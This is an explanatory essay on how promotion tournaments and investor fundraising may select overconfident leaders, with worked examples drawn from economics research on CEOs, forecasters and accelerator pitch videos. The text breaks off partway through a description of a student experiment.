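# Why competitive selection and fundraising tend to promote overconfident leaders

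## What overconfidence is and how leaders are chosen

Overconfidence is a belief about one's ability, knowledge or prospects that is more favourable or more certain than the evidence warrants. Psychologists have documented it for decades, often in students. Economists were slower to look for it in the leaders of large companies. They thought such people would be exempt because firms pick leaders from a small and highly educated group, leaders learn from experience, and boards and markets punish mistakes. Guenzel and Malmendier (2020), in *Behavioral Corporate Finance*, review the research since the mid-2000s and conclude that none of these three factors makes leaders exempt.

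Goel and Thakor (2008), in *Overconfidence, CEO selection, and corporate governance*, describe a puzzle about how boards choose chief executives. An overconfident manager sometimes makes investments that destroy value. In their account, boards fire chief executives whose overconfidence is extreme, so boards can evidently learn of the trait. Yet an overconfident manager has a better chance than a rational one of being appointed by a board that is trying to do right by the shareholders.

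The best-known evidence that overconfident leaders do damage comes from mergers. Executives receive part of their pay as stock options, which are rights to buy the company's shares at a fixed price. Because their salary, reputation and savings already depend on the company, they should normally cash in these options early and invest the money elsewhere. *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (Malmendier and Tate, 2007) classed chief executives as overconfident if they held options into the last year before expiry even though the shares were well above the fixed price. Across 394 large American firms between 1980 and 1994, the odds of making an acquisition were 65% higher under these executives. Investors also reacted worse to their deals, with the buyer's shares falling by an average of 0.90% over the three days around an announcement, compared with 0.12% under other chief executives. The overconfident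 executives typically lost money by holding their options, which suggests they were not acting on good inside information.

Malmendier and Tate (2015), in *Behavioral CEOs*, classify about 40% of chief executives as overconfident in data that start in 1996, up from about 20% in the older sample, though part of the rise may only mean that executives had more options to hold. Directors could run the same test, since American executives must report these trades to the regulator. But an option usually runs for ten years, so a board choosing among candidates for a first appointment will seldom have such a record.

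The harm varies more than the merger figures suggest. Malmendier and Tate (2005), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, argue that overconfident chief executives invest too much when the company has plenty of cash and cut back when they would have to raise money outside, because they think outsiders charge too much for it. *When Overconfident CEOs Deliver Higher Returns* (2026) argues that they can do better than their rivals during waves of acquisitions.

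### Three different errors

"Overconfident" covers several mistakes, and much confusion in this literature comes from treating them as one.

Overestimation means rating one's own ability or performance higher than it is. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, give the example of a student who believes he answered five of ten questions correctly when he answered three correctly.

Overprecision means being too sure of a forecast, and so underestimating the risk around it. Between 2001 and 2011 a quarterly survey at Duke University asked American finance chiefs for the range that they were 80% sure would contain the return on the stock market. As Malmendier and Tate report, the ranges contained it 36% of the time. If the ranges had the right centre and returns follow a bell curve, that hit rate means the finance chiefs pictured a spread of outcomes little more than a third as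 wide as the true one. (If the centres were off as well, the spread they had in mind may have been less bad than that.)

Optimism means giving good outcomes too high a probability, whether or not they depend on one's own ability. A restaurant owner who puts the chance of a sunny summer at 80%, in a town where half the summers are sunny, is optimistic about something her ability doesn't affect. In *We Should Totally Open a Restaurant*, Heger and Papageorge (2015) designed an experiment to separate this error from misplaced confidence in one's own performance. In the published version (2018), they report that the two tend to occur in the same people, and that researchers who ignore optimism will wrongly label 30% of the observations as over- or underconfident.

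A model of one of these errors may not apply to the others, because they lead to different behaviour and occur in different situations. An overprecise manager can take on too much risk without believing she is talented. A manager who overestimates his talent can overpay for an acquisition even while correctly judging how widely the outcomes could vary.

Moore and Healy also show that whether people overestimate or underestimate their performance can depend on the difficulty of the task, and they explain this without assuming vanity. Suppose someone expects to score 5 on a ten-question quiz and afterwards has only a gut feeling about how she did. If she is sensible, she won't trust that feeling completely, and her estimate will be a weighted average of the feeling and her original expectation. With equal weights, a true score of 1 on a hard quiz leads to an estimate of 3 on average, and a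 true score of 9 on an easy quiz leads to an estimate of 7. She overestimates herself on the hard quiz and underestimates herself on the easy one, even though she reasoned properly from poor information both times.

She knows even less about how other people did, so she relies more on her prior expectation. If she guesses that the others scored 4 on the hard quiz and 6 on the easy one, she will think she did worse than average on the hard quiz, where she overrated her own score, and better than average on the easy one, where she underrated it. Moore and Healy use a separate word, overplacement, for mistakenly thinking you are better than others. Building a company is hard, so on their theory founders should tend to overrate how well they will do and, if anything, underrate how they compare with rivals.

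Moore and Healy found overprecision more persistent than the other forms of overconfidence, and cases of people who are too unsure are scarce. In a conference poster, Li (2024) reported that overestimation did not carry over from one task to another in the same people, while overprecision might, depending on how the researcher asks. This matters because a board or an investor can select for a trait, even by accident, only if it carries over from the selection process to the job.

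The merger evidence and the theory of how leaders are selected concern different errors. Malmendier and Tate state that they study people who overestimate future outcomes, not people whose confidence intervals are too narrow. Goel and Thakor's model, the one most often cited to explain why overconfident people get the job, is about managers with the second error, called overprecision. The same person may well make both errors, but the definitions don't guarantee it.

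### Two gates

A person can come to lead a company by promotion inside a firm or by raising money to start one.

Few employees reach the top of a company. Guenzel and Malmendier calculate that in American firms large enough to report their workforce, 9% of employees are entry- or mid-level managers and 2% are senior managers. About 0.002% of the country's labour force run a listed company. The people who reach these positions have usually worked for decades, and at each step their results were compared with their colleagues'. This is a promotion contest, which economists call a tournament, and the candidate with the best observed result gets the job.

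The board's evidence, though, is noisy. A division's good year reflects the manager's ability, the size of the risks she took and how they turned out, and the accounts show only the combined result. Firms rely on such results even when better predictors exist. Guenzel and Malmendier cite a study of 214 sales firms that chose managers largely on current job performance and gave less weight to the characteristics that predicted skill at managing. They also point out that a bias that helps someone win the top job probably helped in every earlier promotion, so the finalists may be unrepresentative before the board considers them.

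When investors first fund a new company, there may be no results to judge. They have a plan, a forecast and the person presenting them, and the founder may also have started an earlier company. Investors in later rounds can look at sales or a working product, but the company wouldn't have those results without the first investment, which is based on a person's account of the future. Fundraising is the only selection founders go through, since nobody promoted them and no board compared their division's results with a colleague's.

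There is little direct evidence on which traits help people get selected as leaders. Kaplan and Sorensen, whose work Guenzel and Malmendier summarise, used a consulting firm's assessments of more than 2,600 candidates for top posts. Candidates for chief executive of venture-backed companies scored as particularly charismatic, meaning strong on enthusiasm and persuasion relative to analytical skill. Founders also scored high on charisma, while candidates at listed companies were much more analytical. This fits the idea that investors respond to conviction but does not establish it, since charisma is not the same as overconfidence, and Guenzel and Malmendier's claim that founders are likely to be overconfident is a conjecture.

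Overconfident executives at established companies seem to avoid selling shares because they think the market prices them too low. Overconfident founders still seek investors, probably because they can't fall back on a company's cash as those executives can. A founder with little money of her own must sell shares at a price she thinks is too low or give up the project.

### Selected, drawn in, or changed by the job

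Suppose a survey finds that chief executives are more overconfident than the people who work for them. There are at least three possible explanations. The board or investors may have chosen the more overconfident candidates, knowingly or not. The candidates as a group may already have been overconfident, because overconfidence led them to compete for the job. Or the executives may have become overconfident after they were appointed.

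Founders may be overconfident partly because overconfident people are more likely to start businesses. In *Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship*, Åstebro, Herz and colleagues note that entrepreneurs do not seem to earn the exceptional returns that theory once predicted, which makes it harder to see why so many people try. Mistaken hopes would help explain it. Nesta's *Optimism and Entrepreneurship* cites a survey of 6,000 American entrepreneurs who were more optimistic than people of similar education, wealth and background. It also cites studies in which entrepreneurs were more confident in the accuracy of their predictions than managers of large companies were. But these comparisons look at people after they have started a business, and often after somebody has funded it, so they cannot show how much of the difference existed when those people decided to start.

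The evidence is more specific for confidence acquired in office. Billett and Qian (2008), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Born or Made?*, followed individual chief executives through successive acquisitions. Share prices barely reacted to their first deals but fell on later ones, and a good outcome made another deal more likely but did not improve it. Billett and Qian read this as self-attribution bias, the habit of crediting success to oneself and failure to circumstances, though an executive who bought the best target first might produce a similar pattern. A chief executive's job makes the habit easy to acquire. Guenzel and Malmendier note that large acquisitions are rare, that their effects are hard to separate from everything else that happens to a company, and that people grow more overconfident when they feel in control.

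These explanations call for different remedies. A board that selects for overconfidence can change how it interprets candidates' results, but that will not help much if the job itself makes people overconfident. If selection is the cause, the candidates who got the job should be more overconfident than those who did not; if entry is, candidates should be more overconfident than everyone else; and if the job is, the same person should become more overconfident over time. Much of the literature has data on sitting chief executives at only one point in time, which is not enough to distinguish these causes. The subject here is selection and entry, so confidence acquired in office matters only as a rival explanation of the same data.

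### Taking risks without any mistake

People also take large risks with perfectly accurate beliefs, and two ideas from economics are needed to keep those cases separate.

Risk aversion is a preference for a safer prospect over a riskier one with the same or a somewhat higher average payoff. A common model subtracts a penalty for variance, the square of the typical spread of outcomes, from the expected payoff. Suppose a manager values a project at its expected profit in millions of dollars minus 0.05 times the variance. Project A has an expected profit of 12 and a spread of 12, so she values it at 12 − 7.2 = 4.8. Project B has an expected profit of 8 and a spread of 4, so she values it at 8 − 0.8 = 7.2 and picks it. An overprecise manager with the same variance penalty, who believes every spread is half its true size, values A at 10.2 and B at 7.8, and picks A. A manager who sees the spreads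 correctly but has a variance penalty only a fifth as large also picks A.

The two managers who chose A look identical from the outside. Åstebro and colleagues make the same point about entrepreneurs: overconfidence can look like low risk aversion, but it comes from misjudging probabilities, whereas risk aversion is a preference. If the overprecise manager saw the true figures, she would go back to B, while her colleague would stay with A. Shareholders who have invested in many companies may be happy with either manager, since they care mostly about expected profit, which is higher for A.

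Limited liability is the legal rule that a company's owners can lose only what they put into it. Suppose a venture has a 10% chance of gaining $50 million and a 90% chance of doing $20 million of damage. It loses $13 million on average across everyone affected, but an owner who has put in $1 million, and can lose only that, expects to gain $4.1 million. She may go ahead even if she judges the odds correctly, because creditors or strangers will bear most of the loss. Anyone claiming that a leader's gamble shows overconfidence has to rule out this explanation first.

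### Four views, and a question about AI

Economists explain overconfident leaders in four broad ways. The first, central to Goel and Thakor's model, is that promotion contests reward people who take risks without realising it, because the best result in a large field often comes from one of them. The second is that investors who cannot observe a project's quality respond to the founder's confidence instead, so founders who sincerely believe in a weak project get money that a candid founder would not. The third is that overconfident leaders are useful, either because they offset excessive caution or because, as in a model by Antonio Bernardo and Ivo Welch, they act on their own information when everyone else is copying the crowd. The fourth is that honest errors are enough to produce overconfident leaders even if nobody is biased, since people who act on high estimates will, on average, have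 estimated too high.

The same reasoning is relevant to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They need very large amounts of outside capital, and founders still lead several of them. Some of those founders have spoken publicly about catastrophic risk, meaning the chance that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The four views were not devised to explain whether the markets that fund these companies favour founders who underrate that risk, and they do not all imply the same answer. The answer depends largely on which error a founder makes. She might overrate her own company's ability to keep a system under control, be far too sure of a low estimate of the risk, or believe that AI will turn out well whoever builds it. Investors could reward one of these errors without rewarding the others.

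## The view that promotion contests reward risk taken by mistake

In Goel and Thakor's model, a board sees how each manager's project turned out but not how much risk the manager took. Managers who gamble without realising it therefore win the top job disproportionately often, even when every director would rather avoid them.

### The model step by step

More than two managers compete for one post as chief executive. They differ in ability, but nobody, including the managers themselves, knows who the able ones are. Each runs a project and decides how much risk to take. When the projects end, the board looks at the payoffs and chooses the chief executive.

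The payoff reflects ability, risk and luck together. A simple way to write it is

payoff = A + R × luck

where A is the manager's ability, R is the amount of risk in the project, and luck is a random number that averages zero. A manager with a larger R has better good years and worse bad years, but the same average. The board observes only the payoff.

Under Goel and Thakor's Lemma 1, the board promotes the manager with the highest payoff. They derive this from what a sensible board would do, without assuming that directors are naive. The board can't separate ability from luck, but able managers get high payoffs more often, so it should expect the manager with the highest payoff to be the most able.

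Goel and Thakor work out in Propositions 1 to 3 how much risk the managers take, how this changes an overconfident manager's odds of promotion, and how ability and overconfidence are related among those promoted.

Any contest with a single prize encourages risk. The manager who comes second gets no more of the prize than the one who comes last, so for the promotion, a disastrous result is little worse than a decent one. But a risk-averse manager still dislikes wide swings in a project on which his pay and reputation depend. A rational manager therefore increases risk only to the level, called R*, where a slightly better chance of promotion is no longer worth the added risk.

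The overconfident manager in this model is overprecise. When a project's true risk is R, she believes it is R/C, where C is above 1. Like the other managers, she aims for a risk of R*. But the project she picks, believing its risk is R*, has a true risk of CR*. If R* is 2 and C is 1.5, she takes a risk of 3 and thinks she has taken a risk of 2. The finance chiefs in the Duke survey would have a C of about 2.7, although they were forecasting the stock market, not their own projects.

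The extra risk improves her odds of promotion, and her mistake matters only because it leads her to take that risk. A manager who cares less about risk and knowingly picks a project with a risk of 3 would win just as often. So this kind of contest should favour bold managers as well as those who misjudge risk. To support Goel and Thakor's explanation in particular, a researcher would have to show that chief executives misjudge the risk they take.

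### Twenty managers and four payoffs

Goel and Thakor illustrate the effect with 20 managers and four payoff levels. The example below uses its own round numbers to make the sums easy.

Suppose half of all managers are able and add $1 million to what their project would otherwise make, while the other half subtract $1 million. In a project with moderate risk, luck adds or subtracts another $2 million, with even odds. A manager who takes moderate risk therefore has four possible payoffs, in millions of dollars, of +3, +1, −1 and −3, each with a 25% chance. In a project with high risk, luck adds or subtracts $3 million instead, so the payoffs are +4, +2, −2 and −4.

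If all 20 managers take moderate risk, each has a 5% chance of promotion. Suppose instead that 19 take moderate risk and one takes high risk because she is overconfident. She gets +4 a quarter of the time and wins, because nobody else can match it. If she gets +2, she wins only when none of the other 19 gets +3, which has a probability of 0.75^19, or about 0.4%. If she gets −2 or −4, she has almost no chance. Overall, she wins about 25% of the time, five times as often as if she had taken moderate risk, and each of the others wins just under 4% of the time.

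She is also far more likely than anyone else to finish last. But the board wouldn't promote her if she finished tenth either, so finishing last is no worse for her in the contest.

The number of contestants matters a great deal. The same sums for smaller fields, always with one overconfident manager, come out as follows.

| Managers in the contest | Chance that the overconfident manager wins | Chance if everyone takes the same risk |
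|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 41% | 33% |
| 5 | 33% | 20% |
| 10 | 27% | 10% |
| 20 | 25% | 5% |

Against a single rival, hidden risk brings her no advantage. Her +4 beats all four of his possible payoffs, her +2 beats three, her −2 beats one and her −4 beats none, so she wins 50% of the time overall. A single rival is as likely to do badly as to do well, so she sometimes loses a contest that an ordinary result would have won, and these losses exactly offset the contests she wins with an extraordinary result. Against 19 rivals, she has to beat the best of them, who will almost certainly have done very well, so only an extraordinary result is good enough. This is why Goel and Thakor's argument requires more than two managers.

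The effect on the company's leadership grows quickly as overconfidence becomes more common. If five of the 20 managers are overconfident, there is a 76% chance that at least one of them gets +4, so this quarter of the field takes the job about three quarters of the time.

Payoffs that come in steps exaggerate these effects. They would also let an alert board infer from a +4 that the manager had gambled, which it couldn't do from real accounts. The effect is smaller in a model with continuous payoffs. Suppose ability and luck both follow bell curves, and luck varies as widely as ability for ordinary managers but twice as widely for the overconfident one, so that C is 2. She then wins about 13% of the time in a field of 20, which is still more than two and a half times her equal share of 5%.

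### What happens to ability

Nothing in the model requires the board to make a mistake. A board that could see how much risk each manager took would mark down a lucky gambler, but the board in the model can't see it, and picking the best result is the most sensible thing it can do. The directors might know that contests favour the overconfident and still have no better rule. (Whether the winner's overconfidence then helps or harms the company is a separate matter in Goel and Thakor's paper, and they argue that a moderate amount can help.)

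Nor do Goel and Thakor claim that contests fill top jobs with incompetent people. In the four-payoff example the winner is able 99.7% of the time whether or not one of the 20 is overconfident, because +3 and +4 are both out of reach for a manager who isn't able. In the bell-curve version there is a small loss. The average winner is 1.32 standard deviations more able than the average candidate when everyone judges risk correctly, and 1.25 when one candidate doesn't. (A standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely a quantity varies.)

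Among the winners, though, ability and overconfidence become negatively correlated, even if they were unrelated among the candidates. Winning takes an excellent result, which comes from some mixture of ability and luck. The overconfident manager's luck varies more, so when she wins, luck is more likely to be the reason. In the bell-curve version, rational winners average 1.33 standard deviations above the typical candidate in ability, while overconfident winners average only 0.69.

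This complicates research on sitting chief executives. If overconfident ones make worse acquisitions, their beliefs may be to blame. But on Goel and Thakor's account they would also tend to be less able than the other chief executives, simply because of how they got the job, and less able people might make worse acquisitions whatever they believed. (For Malmendier and Tate's merger results, this holds only as far as overestimation and overprecision go together.)

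### Getting promoted through effort

Overconfident people can also win promotion without taking any hidden risk. Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler (2023), in *Overconfidence and Gender Equality in the Labor Market*, describe a contest in which overconfident workers win because they put in more effort. Studies tend to find more overconfidence among men, and the paper is an attempt to explain part of the gap between men's and women's careers. The mechanism would also work between two colleagues of the same gender if one were more overconfident.

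In the model, two workers, A and B, compete for one promotion. Each has an ability between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, so the average is 0.5. Worker A overestimates his ability. In the numerical example, he thinks it is drawn from a distribution with an average of 0.67. The firm and worker B know he is wrong, and he knows they disagree with him.

A worker's output early in his career depends on his effort multiplied by his ability. Effort also gives him knowledge he keeps. The firm wants the more productive manager, and a manager's productivity is his ability plus q times his early effort, where q measures how much he learns from that effort.

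Ability multiplies the effect of effort, so an hour of work achieves more for an able person than for a less able one. Worker A overestimates his ability, so he also overestimates how much each extra hour will improve his chances, and he works more hours. His extra effort then makes B see less point in competing.

When q is 2, A's effort is 0.324 and B's is 0.308. A wins 53.2% of the time, though he expects to win 69.8% of the time. A's expected ability if promoted is 0.656, compared with 0.677 for B. The difference arises because what A has learned lets him win with slightly less ability than B, so B can win only if she is abler by enough to make up for it. A's expected productivity as a manager is still higher, at 1.305 compared with 1.294 for B, which is what the firm wants. The firm gives up very little ability overall. The average expected ability of the promoted worker, weighted by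 how often each one wins, is 0.666, compared with 0.667 if both workers had accurate beliefs.

These effects are much smaller than those in the 20-manager example, but both sets of numbers depend on invented values, so comparing them tells us little about real firms. Bastani and colleagues also show that overconfidence can hurt A. When q is 0.5, he wins only 51.1% of the time, and his extra effort leaves him slightly worse off than B.

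The two models lead to a similar result for quite different reasons. Worker A overestimates his ability, while Goel and Thakor's manager misjudges risk. A has an advantage even against a single rival. Luck doesn't affect the workers' output, and in equilibrium the firm can deduce each worker's ability exactly from it. So the firm knows how able A is and that he is overconfident, and promotes him anyway because he has become the better manager.

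The result depends on effort being worth more to able people. A later version of the paper, *Overconfidence and Gender Gaps in Career Outcomes* (2025), also examines the case where effort and ability can replace each other. Both workers then try equally hard, and A loses his advantage. A pass-fail reward can work this way, since someone who thinks he is talented may conclude that he can pass without much preparation.

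As evidence, Bastani and colleagues point out that women win fewer promotions than men and that, according to several studies, women in senior posts tend to be more able or better educated than their male peers. The model predicts this pattern if men are the more overconfident group. But the same pattern would appear if firms simply demanded more of women, an explanation found in some of the same research. Bastani and colleagues also cite an estimate by Adamecz-Völgyi and Shure that overconfidence accounts for between 5% and 11% of the gender gap in top jobs. If that is about right, overconfidence has a real but limited influence on who gets to the top.

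### When a correct forecast is a bad sign

Lemma 1 works only if a better result is always a better sign of ability, and this can fail at the extremes. Suppose the board in the bell-curve version knows that one candidate in 20 is overconfident but can't tell which. Its best estimate of a candidate's ability rises with the payoff until the payoff is about three standard deviations above an ordinary result. The estimate peaks there, at 1.7 standard deviations above the average candidate. It falls to 1.4 for a payoff 4.2 standard deviations above ordinary, because such an extreme result probably came from a gamble. These results are too rare to change the odds of promotion much, but a board that saw one would have reason to be suspicious.

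Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, make a stronger argument of this type about forecasts. They observe that firms promote managers who correctly predicted a big hit, and argue that such a prediction may be a sign of poor forecasting ability, meaning low average accuracy over many forecasts. According to *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, a summary of the research from Fang's university, NYU Stern, this is because extreme outcomes are very rare. Managers who consider all the available information seldom predict one, while people who overreact to a signal predict them often and are therefore sometimes right.

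An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the success of new products follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a big hit is anything above 2, which is about one product in 44. Before each launch, every forecaster receives a private tip equal to the true figure plus an error that also has a standard deviation of 1.

A sensible forecaster knows that half of the variation in the tips is error, so he forecasts half the value of each tip. (Moore and Healy's quiz taker reasoned the same way.) A forecaster who overreacts treats each noisy tip as if it were exact, which is overprecision.

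| | Sensible forecaster | Forecaster who overreacts |
|---|---|---|
| Products for which a big hit is predicted | 0.23% | 7.9% |
| Share of those predictions that come true | 61% | 18% |
| Products correctly predicted to be a big hit | 0.14% | 1.4% |
| Typical size of error over all forecasts | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The sensible forecaster is better, because his overall errors are smaller and he is usually right when he predicts a big hit. But the forecaster who overreacts predicts so many big hits that she gets ten times as many right. If the two types are equally common, about ten of every eleven people who correctly predicted a given big hit will be ones who overreact. A firm that promoted someone for predicting the hit would probably be promoting the worse forecaster.

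The conclusion is weaker if forecasters also differ in how much they know. Someone whose tips had errors half as large, and who used them sensibly, would correctly predict a big hit for 0.9% of products, close to the 1.4% for the person who overreacts. So a correct bold forecast can come from an expert or from somebody impulsive, and a firm can't tell which is more likely without some idea of how common each type is. Denrell and Fang allow for this, since they claim only that success *may* indicate poor judgment.

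*Predicting the Next Big Thing* tested the idea in two ways. Its two lab experiments fit the model. Denrell (2013) summarised the lab work in a Harvard Business Review interview, *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, saying that people who made wild but successful bets were on average the worst predictors, and that personality seemed to explain who made them. Lab experiments can show that the mechanism operates when the experimenter controls the incentives. Outside the lab, people may have other reasons for bold forecasts, such as getting on television, which may be unrelated to how they judge evidence.

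The other test used a Wall Street Journal survey in which about 50 economists predicted inflation, interest rates and other figures. Keohane (2011) explains in *That guy who called the big one?* that Denrell and Fang took the forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction. Economists with better records on these extreme outcomes had worse records overall. The analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst overall record. Denrell reports that this analyst's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

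Sung Won Sohn, who ran a bank in California, came first in the survey for 2005. He had visited a company that couldn't make $250 jeans fast enough to meet demand, decided that people must have plenty of money, and raised his forecasts of growth and inflation while other economists were lowering theirs. In the previous two rankings he had come 43rd and 49th out of 55. The latest ranking alone would have made him look like the best economist in the country.

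A critical post on Daily Speculations, a blog about markets, gives the correlation between success at extreme forecasts and average error as 0.53. It objects that three years of data is very little and that the statistic is biased towards this result. Both objections have some merit. Some correlation is likely from arithmetic alone, because only someone who strays far from the consensus can correctly predict an extreme outcome, and that person will have large errors whenever the outcome lands near the consensus.

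But Denrell and Fang also explain their result by this arithmetic, so showing that it is at work doesn't refute them. The short period is the more serious weakness. Economic outcomes in neighbouring surveys are closely related, so three years may contain only a few independent surprises. With other surprises, a different group of economists might have looked foolish. The finding about the analyst with six hits concerns only one person.

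Average error may also be the wrong standard. A fund that invests in new companies can lose money on most of them and still do well if it owns part of one enormous success. Such a fund might find a forecaster who spots hits but raises many false alarms more useful than a cautious one who never predicts a hit. The interviewer made a similar point to Denrell, who replied that a person relying heavily on someone who predicted one big hit probably wouldn't come out ahead. Whether he is right depends on what a false alarm costs. In the invented example, the forecaster who overreacts is wrong about 82% of her big calls, so acting on all of them pays only if a hit earns more than about four and a half times what a failure loses.

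In NYU Stern's summary of the work, Fang warns that firms may promote managers who overconfidently made a series of extreme predictions on intuition and neglected the available data. Goel and Thakor's result is similar, but it concerns projects rather than forecasts. In both cases, overconfidence produces more extreme results than other people get, and the selector looks mainly at the successes.

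### How long a record would undo the effect

If overconfident managers win because of luck, they ought to win less often when the board has more evidence, since luck tends to cancel out over time while ability persists. If the board in the bell-curve version promotes the manager with the best average over several projects, the overconfident manager's chance of winning falls from 13% after one project to about 9% after four and 7% after ten. She makes up 5% of the field, so more than three quarters of her advantage has gone after ten projects.

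But if a project takes a year, the board has to wait ten years, and all 20 candidates have to stay in comparable jobs throughout. That seldom happens, because a manager who does well moves up after a few years, and her new bosses judge her mainly on what she does next.

Repeated short contests can make the problem worse. In the bell-curve version, overconfident managers make up 5% of the candidates in the first contest and 13% of the winners. If 20 of those winners then compete on the strength of one new project each, roughly a quarter of the second round's winners will be overconfident, even though the overconfident managers in that round are less able, on average, than their rivals. A manager can therefore have a long career without being judged on a long record. The rising share of overconfident winners fits Guenzel and Malmendier's remark that a useful bias will have helped in earlier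 promotions too. On these figures, the effect could be large after only two contests.

Averaging also works only if the luck in each result is independent of the luck in earlier ones. Denrell notes that good luck often leads to more good luck, because a firm that has had a great year starts the next one with an advantage. A manager who bets on rising property prices may have ten good years during one long boom. Those ten years provide little more information than a single correct guess, so a board that treats them as separate evidence will be far too confident in her.

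The risk of a rare disaster is even harder to see in a manager's record. A manager might sell insurance against a type of flood that has a 2% chance of occurring in any year. Each year without a flood adds $1 million to her division's profits, but a flood would cost far more than she has ever earned. She has an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one. During that time, the extra profit looks like the result of skill, and each year without a flood makes the board more confident in her. The board would have to wait 34 years for an even chance of seeing the loss. If she sincerely believes that such floods are much rarer than they are, she is making the mistake that Goel and Thakor describe, and a longer record will usually strengthen her case for promotion.

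In the four-payoff example, by contrast, good and bad luck are equally common, so the board would soon see both. The model's prediction about long records depends on how gains and losses are distributed as well as on the size of the risk. A board can quickly see ordinary business risks, such as a product that sells well in some years and poorly in others, but not risks that produce a small steady gain and an occasional catastrophe.

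A record that counts only successful bold forecasts would be worse than no record, because someone with two correct bold calls is even more likely than someone with one to have made many such calls. Denrell makes the same point when he calls two successful bold predictions "more likely a fluke". Counting every forecast would soon expose someone who is wrong about four out of five of her big calls. A manager's record would likewise need to include projects that failed or closed early, which her company may not have tracked well.

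A longer record would not change the effect that Bastani and colleagues describe, because the firm in their model already knows how able each worker is. The overconfident worker wins because his extra effort has made him more productive. Company data could help distinguish this explanation from ordinary hidden risk. If overconfident managers win because of hidden risk, their advantage should be smaller in firms that promote people on many years of comparable results, and it should grow with the number of candidates. If they win because they work harder, their advantage should persist in those firms and appear even with only two candidates.

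## The view that investors fund confidence they mistake for quality

Early investors often have no results to judge, so they look closely at the person presenting the plan. According to this view, a founder who sincerely believes in a weak project is more persuasive than one who doubts it, and investors take her belief as a sign that the project is good.

Overconfidence helps a founder raise money because it makes her sound convinced, even if she takes no hidden risk. Her error is more likely to be overestimation or optimism. The manager in Goel and Thakor's model is overprecise, which benefits her only because it leads her to gamble.

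### Why an investor might respond to conviction

Suppose 100 founders apply to an investor. Twenty have strong projects, and 16 of these founders speak with conviction while the other four are cautious and hedge. Of the 80 with weak projects, 24 wrongly believe their projects are strong and speak with the same conviction. The remaining 56 have doubts that the investor can see.

Of the 40 founders who sound convinced, 16 (40%) have strong projects, compared with only four (about 7%) of the 60 who don't sound convinced. An investor who can't observe quality directly is therefore right to prefer the convinced founders. But if she funds all 40, 60% of the founders she funds will be overconfident, compared with 24% of applicants. She also misses four strong projects whose founders were too candid about their doubts. She makes no mistake in choosing this way, and neither does the board in Goel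 and Thakor's model.

An investor makes a mistake if she treats conviction as stronger evidence of quality than it is. If she thinks that only four founders with weak projects could sound so sure, she will put the chance that a convinced founder has a strong project at 80% (16 out of 20), when it is really 40%. To show that investors mistake confidence for quality, a researcher therefore has to compare what they expected with what happened, since investors can respond to confidence without making this mistake.

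Founders with doubts could also pretend to be convinced. If all 56 did so perfectly, 96 founders would sound convinced, and only 16 of them, about 17%, would have strong projects. That is slightly below the 20% among all applicants, so the investor would have no reason to prefer founders who sound convinced. The view therefore assumes that sincere belief is easier to convey than pretended belief, at least to people who listen to pitches for a living.

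### A study of 1,139 pitch videos

The most detailed evidence on founders' manner comes from accelerators, programmes that give young companies a small investment and some training. In *Persuading Investors*, Hu and Ma (2025) studied 1,139 videos that startups made between 2010 and 2019 to apply to five American accelerators, including Y Combinator and Techstars. They found the videos on sites such as YouTube, where applicants upload them. Half last 68 seconds or less. The accelerators funded 97 of the startups, or 8.5%.

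Hu and Ma used software to score the videos. It checked the speakers' faces ten times a second for happiness, sadness, anger, fear and disgust. It rated their voices for emotion, including how excited and pleasant they sounded. It also transcribed their speech so the researchers could count words that standard dictionaries class as positive, negative, warm or related to ability.

The Pitch Factor combines these scores into a single number using factor analysis, which finds the weighted combination that captures the most variation among the videos. It mainly measures voice, with a correlation of 0.91 with vocal excitement and 0.88 with vocal pleasantness, but only 0.08 with happy facial expressions and 0.06 with warm language. Paid online raters who picked the more positive of two videos agreed with the software about nine times in ten.

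Startups with a Pitch Factor one standard deviation higher were 3.0 percentage points more likely to be funded, a 35% increase on the average rate of 8.5%. The accelerators funded 12.3% of the startups in the top fifth for Pitch Factor and 6.1% of those in the bottom fifth.

The average combines very different effects for men and women. When Hu and Ma analysed all-male and all-female teams separately, the effect was 1.8 points for men and 17 points for women. A joint estimate puts the women's figure at 7.7 points, so its size is uncertain, but an all-male team seems to gain much less from a lively pitch than the overall figure of 35%.

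Better founders may simply speak with more energy. Controlling for the founders' education, seniority and earlier startups reduced the overall effect only slightly, to 2.6 points. Hu and Ma calculate that, under their least favourable assumption, unmeasured differences would have to matter about 1.7 times as much as all the measured ones to explain away the effect. That is unlikely, but it remains possible because the accelerators could read the rest of each application, while the researchers relied on the videos and business databases.

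Founders may also take down their videos after a rejection, which would leave an unrepresentative sample. Of 527 recent videos, 126 disappeared within about nine months, but neither the Pitch Factor nor the accelerator's decision predicted which ones.

### How the lively startups did afterwards

Startups with livelier pitches did worse than the others after they were funded, which suggests that a lively pitch is not a sign of a good company. Among startups that an early investor had backed by 2017, a Pitch Factor one standard deviation higher was associated with an 8.9 percentage point lower chance of raising venture capital again and a 4.3 percentage point lower chance of still having a working website in July 2019. These startups also had fewer employees. The comparisons cover between 132 and 174 startups, depending on the measure.

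Hu and Ma think investors set a lower bar for enthusiastic founders. They don't conclude that enthusiasm harms a company. Suppose project quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 among both lively and subdued founders, and an investor funds lively founders above 70 and subdued ones above 80. The funded projects will then average 85 for lively founders and 90 for subdued ones, solely because the bars differ.

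This reasoning assumes that quality is distributed the same way in both groups. If the best lively founders only reached 90, an unbiased investor who applied a bar of 70 to everyone would still fund lively projects averaging 80 and subdued ones averaging 85.

Hu and Ma couldn't properly test whether lively founders produce more of the huge successes that venture funds depend on, because too few of the startups had existed long enough to be sold or go public. In a rough check of which startups reached the top tenth for funding or employment, they found either a similar negative relation between liveliness and success or no clear one.

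### What the students believed

To learn why delivery affects decisions, Hu and Ma ran an experiment with 102 master's students at the Yale School of Management who had all taken a course in entrepreneurial finance. Each student watched ten videos drawn at random from a set of 62. For each startup, the student decided whether to invest and estimated the chance that it would still be in business three years after getting funding. Students earned course points for choosing startups that had done well and for estimating accurately.

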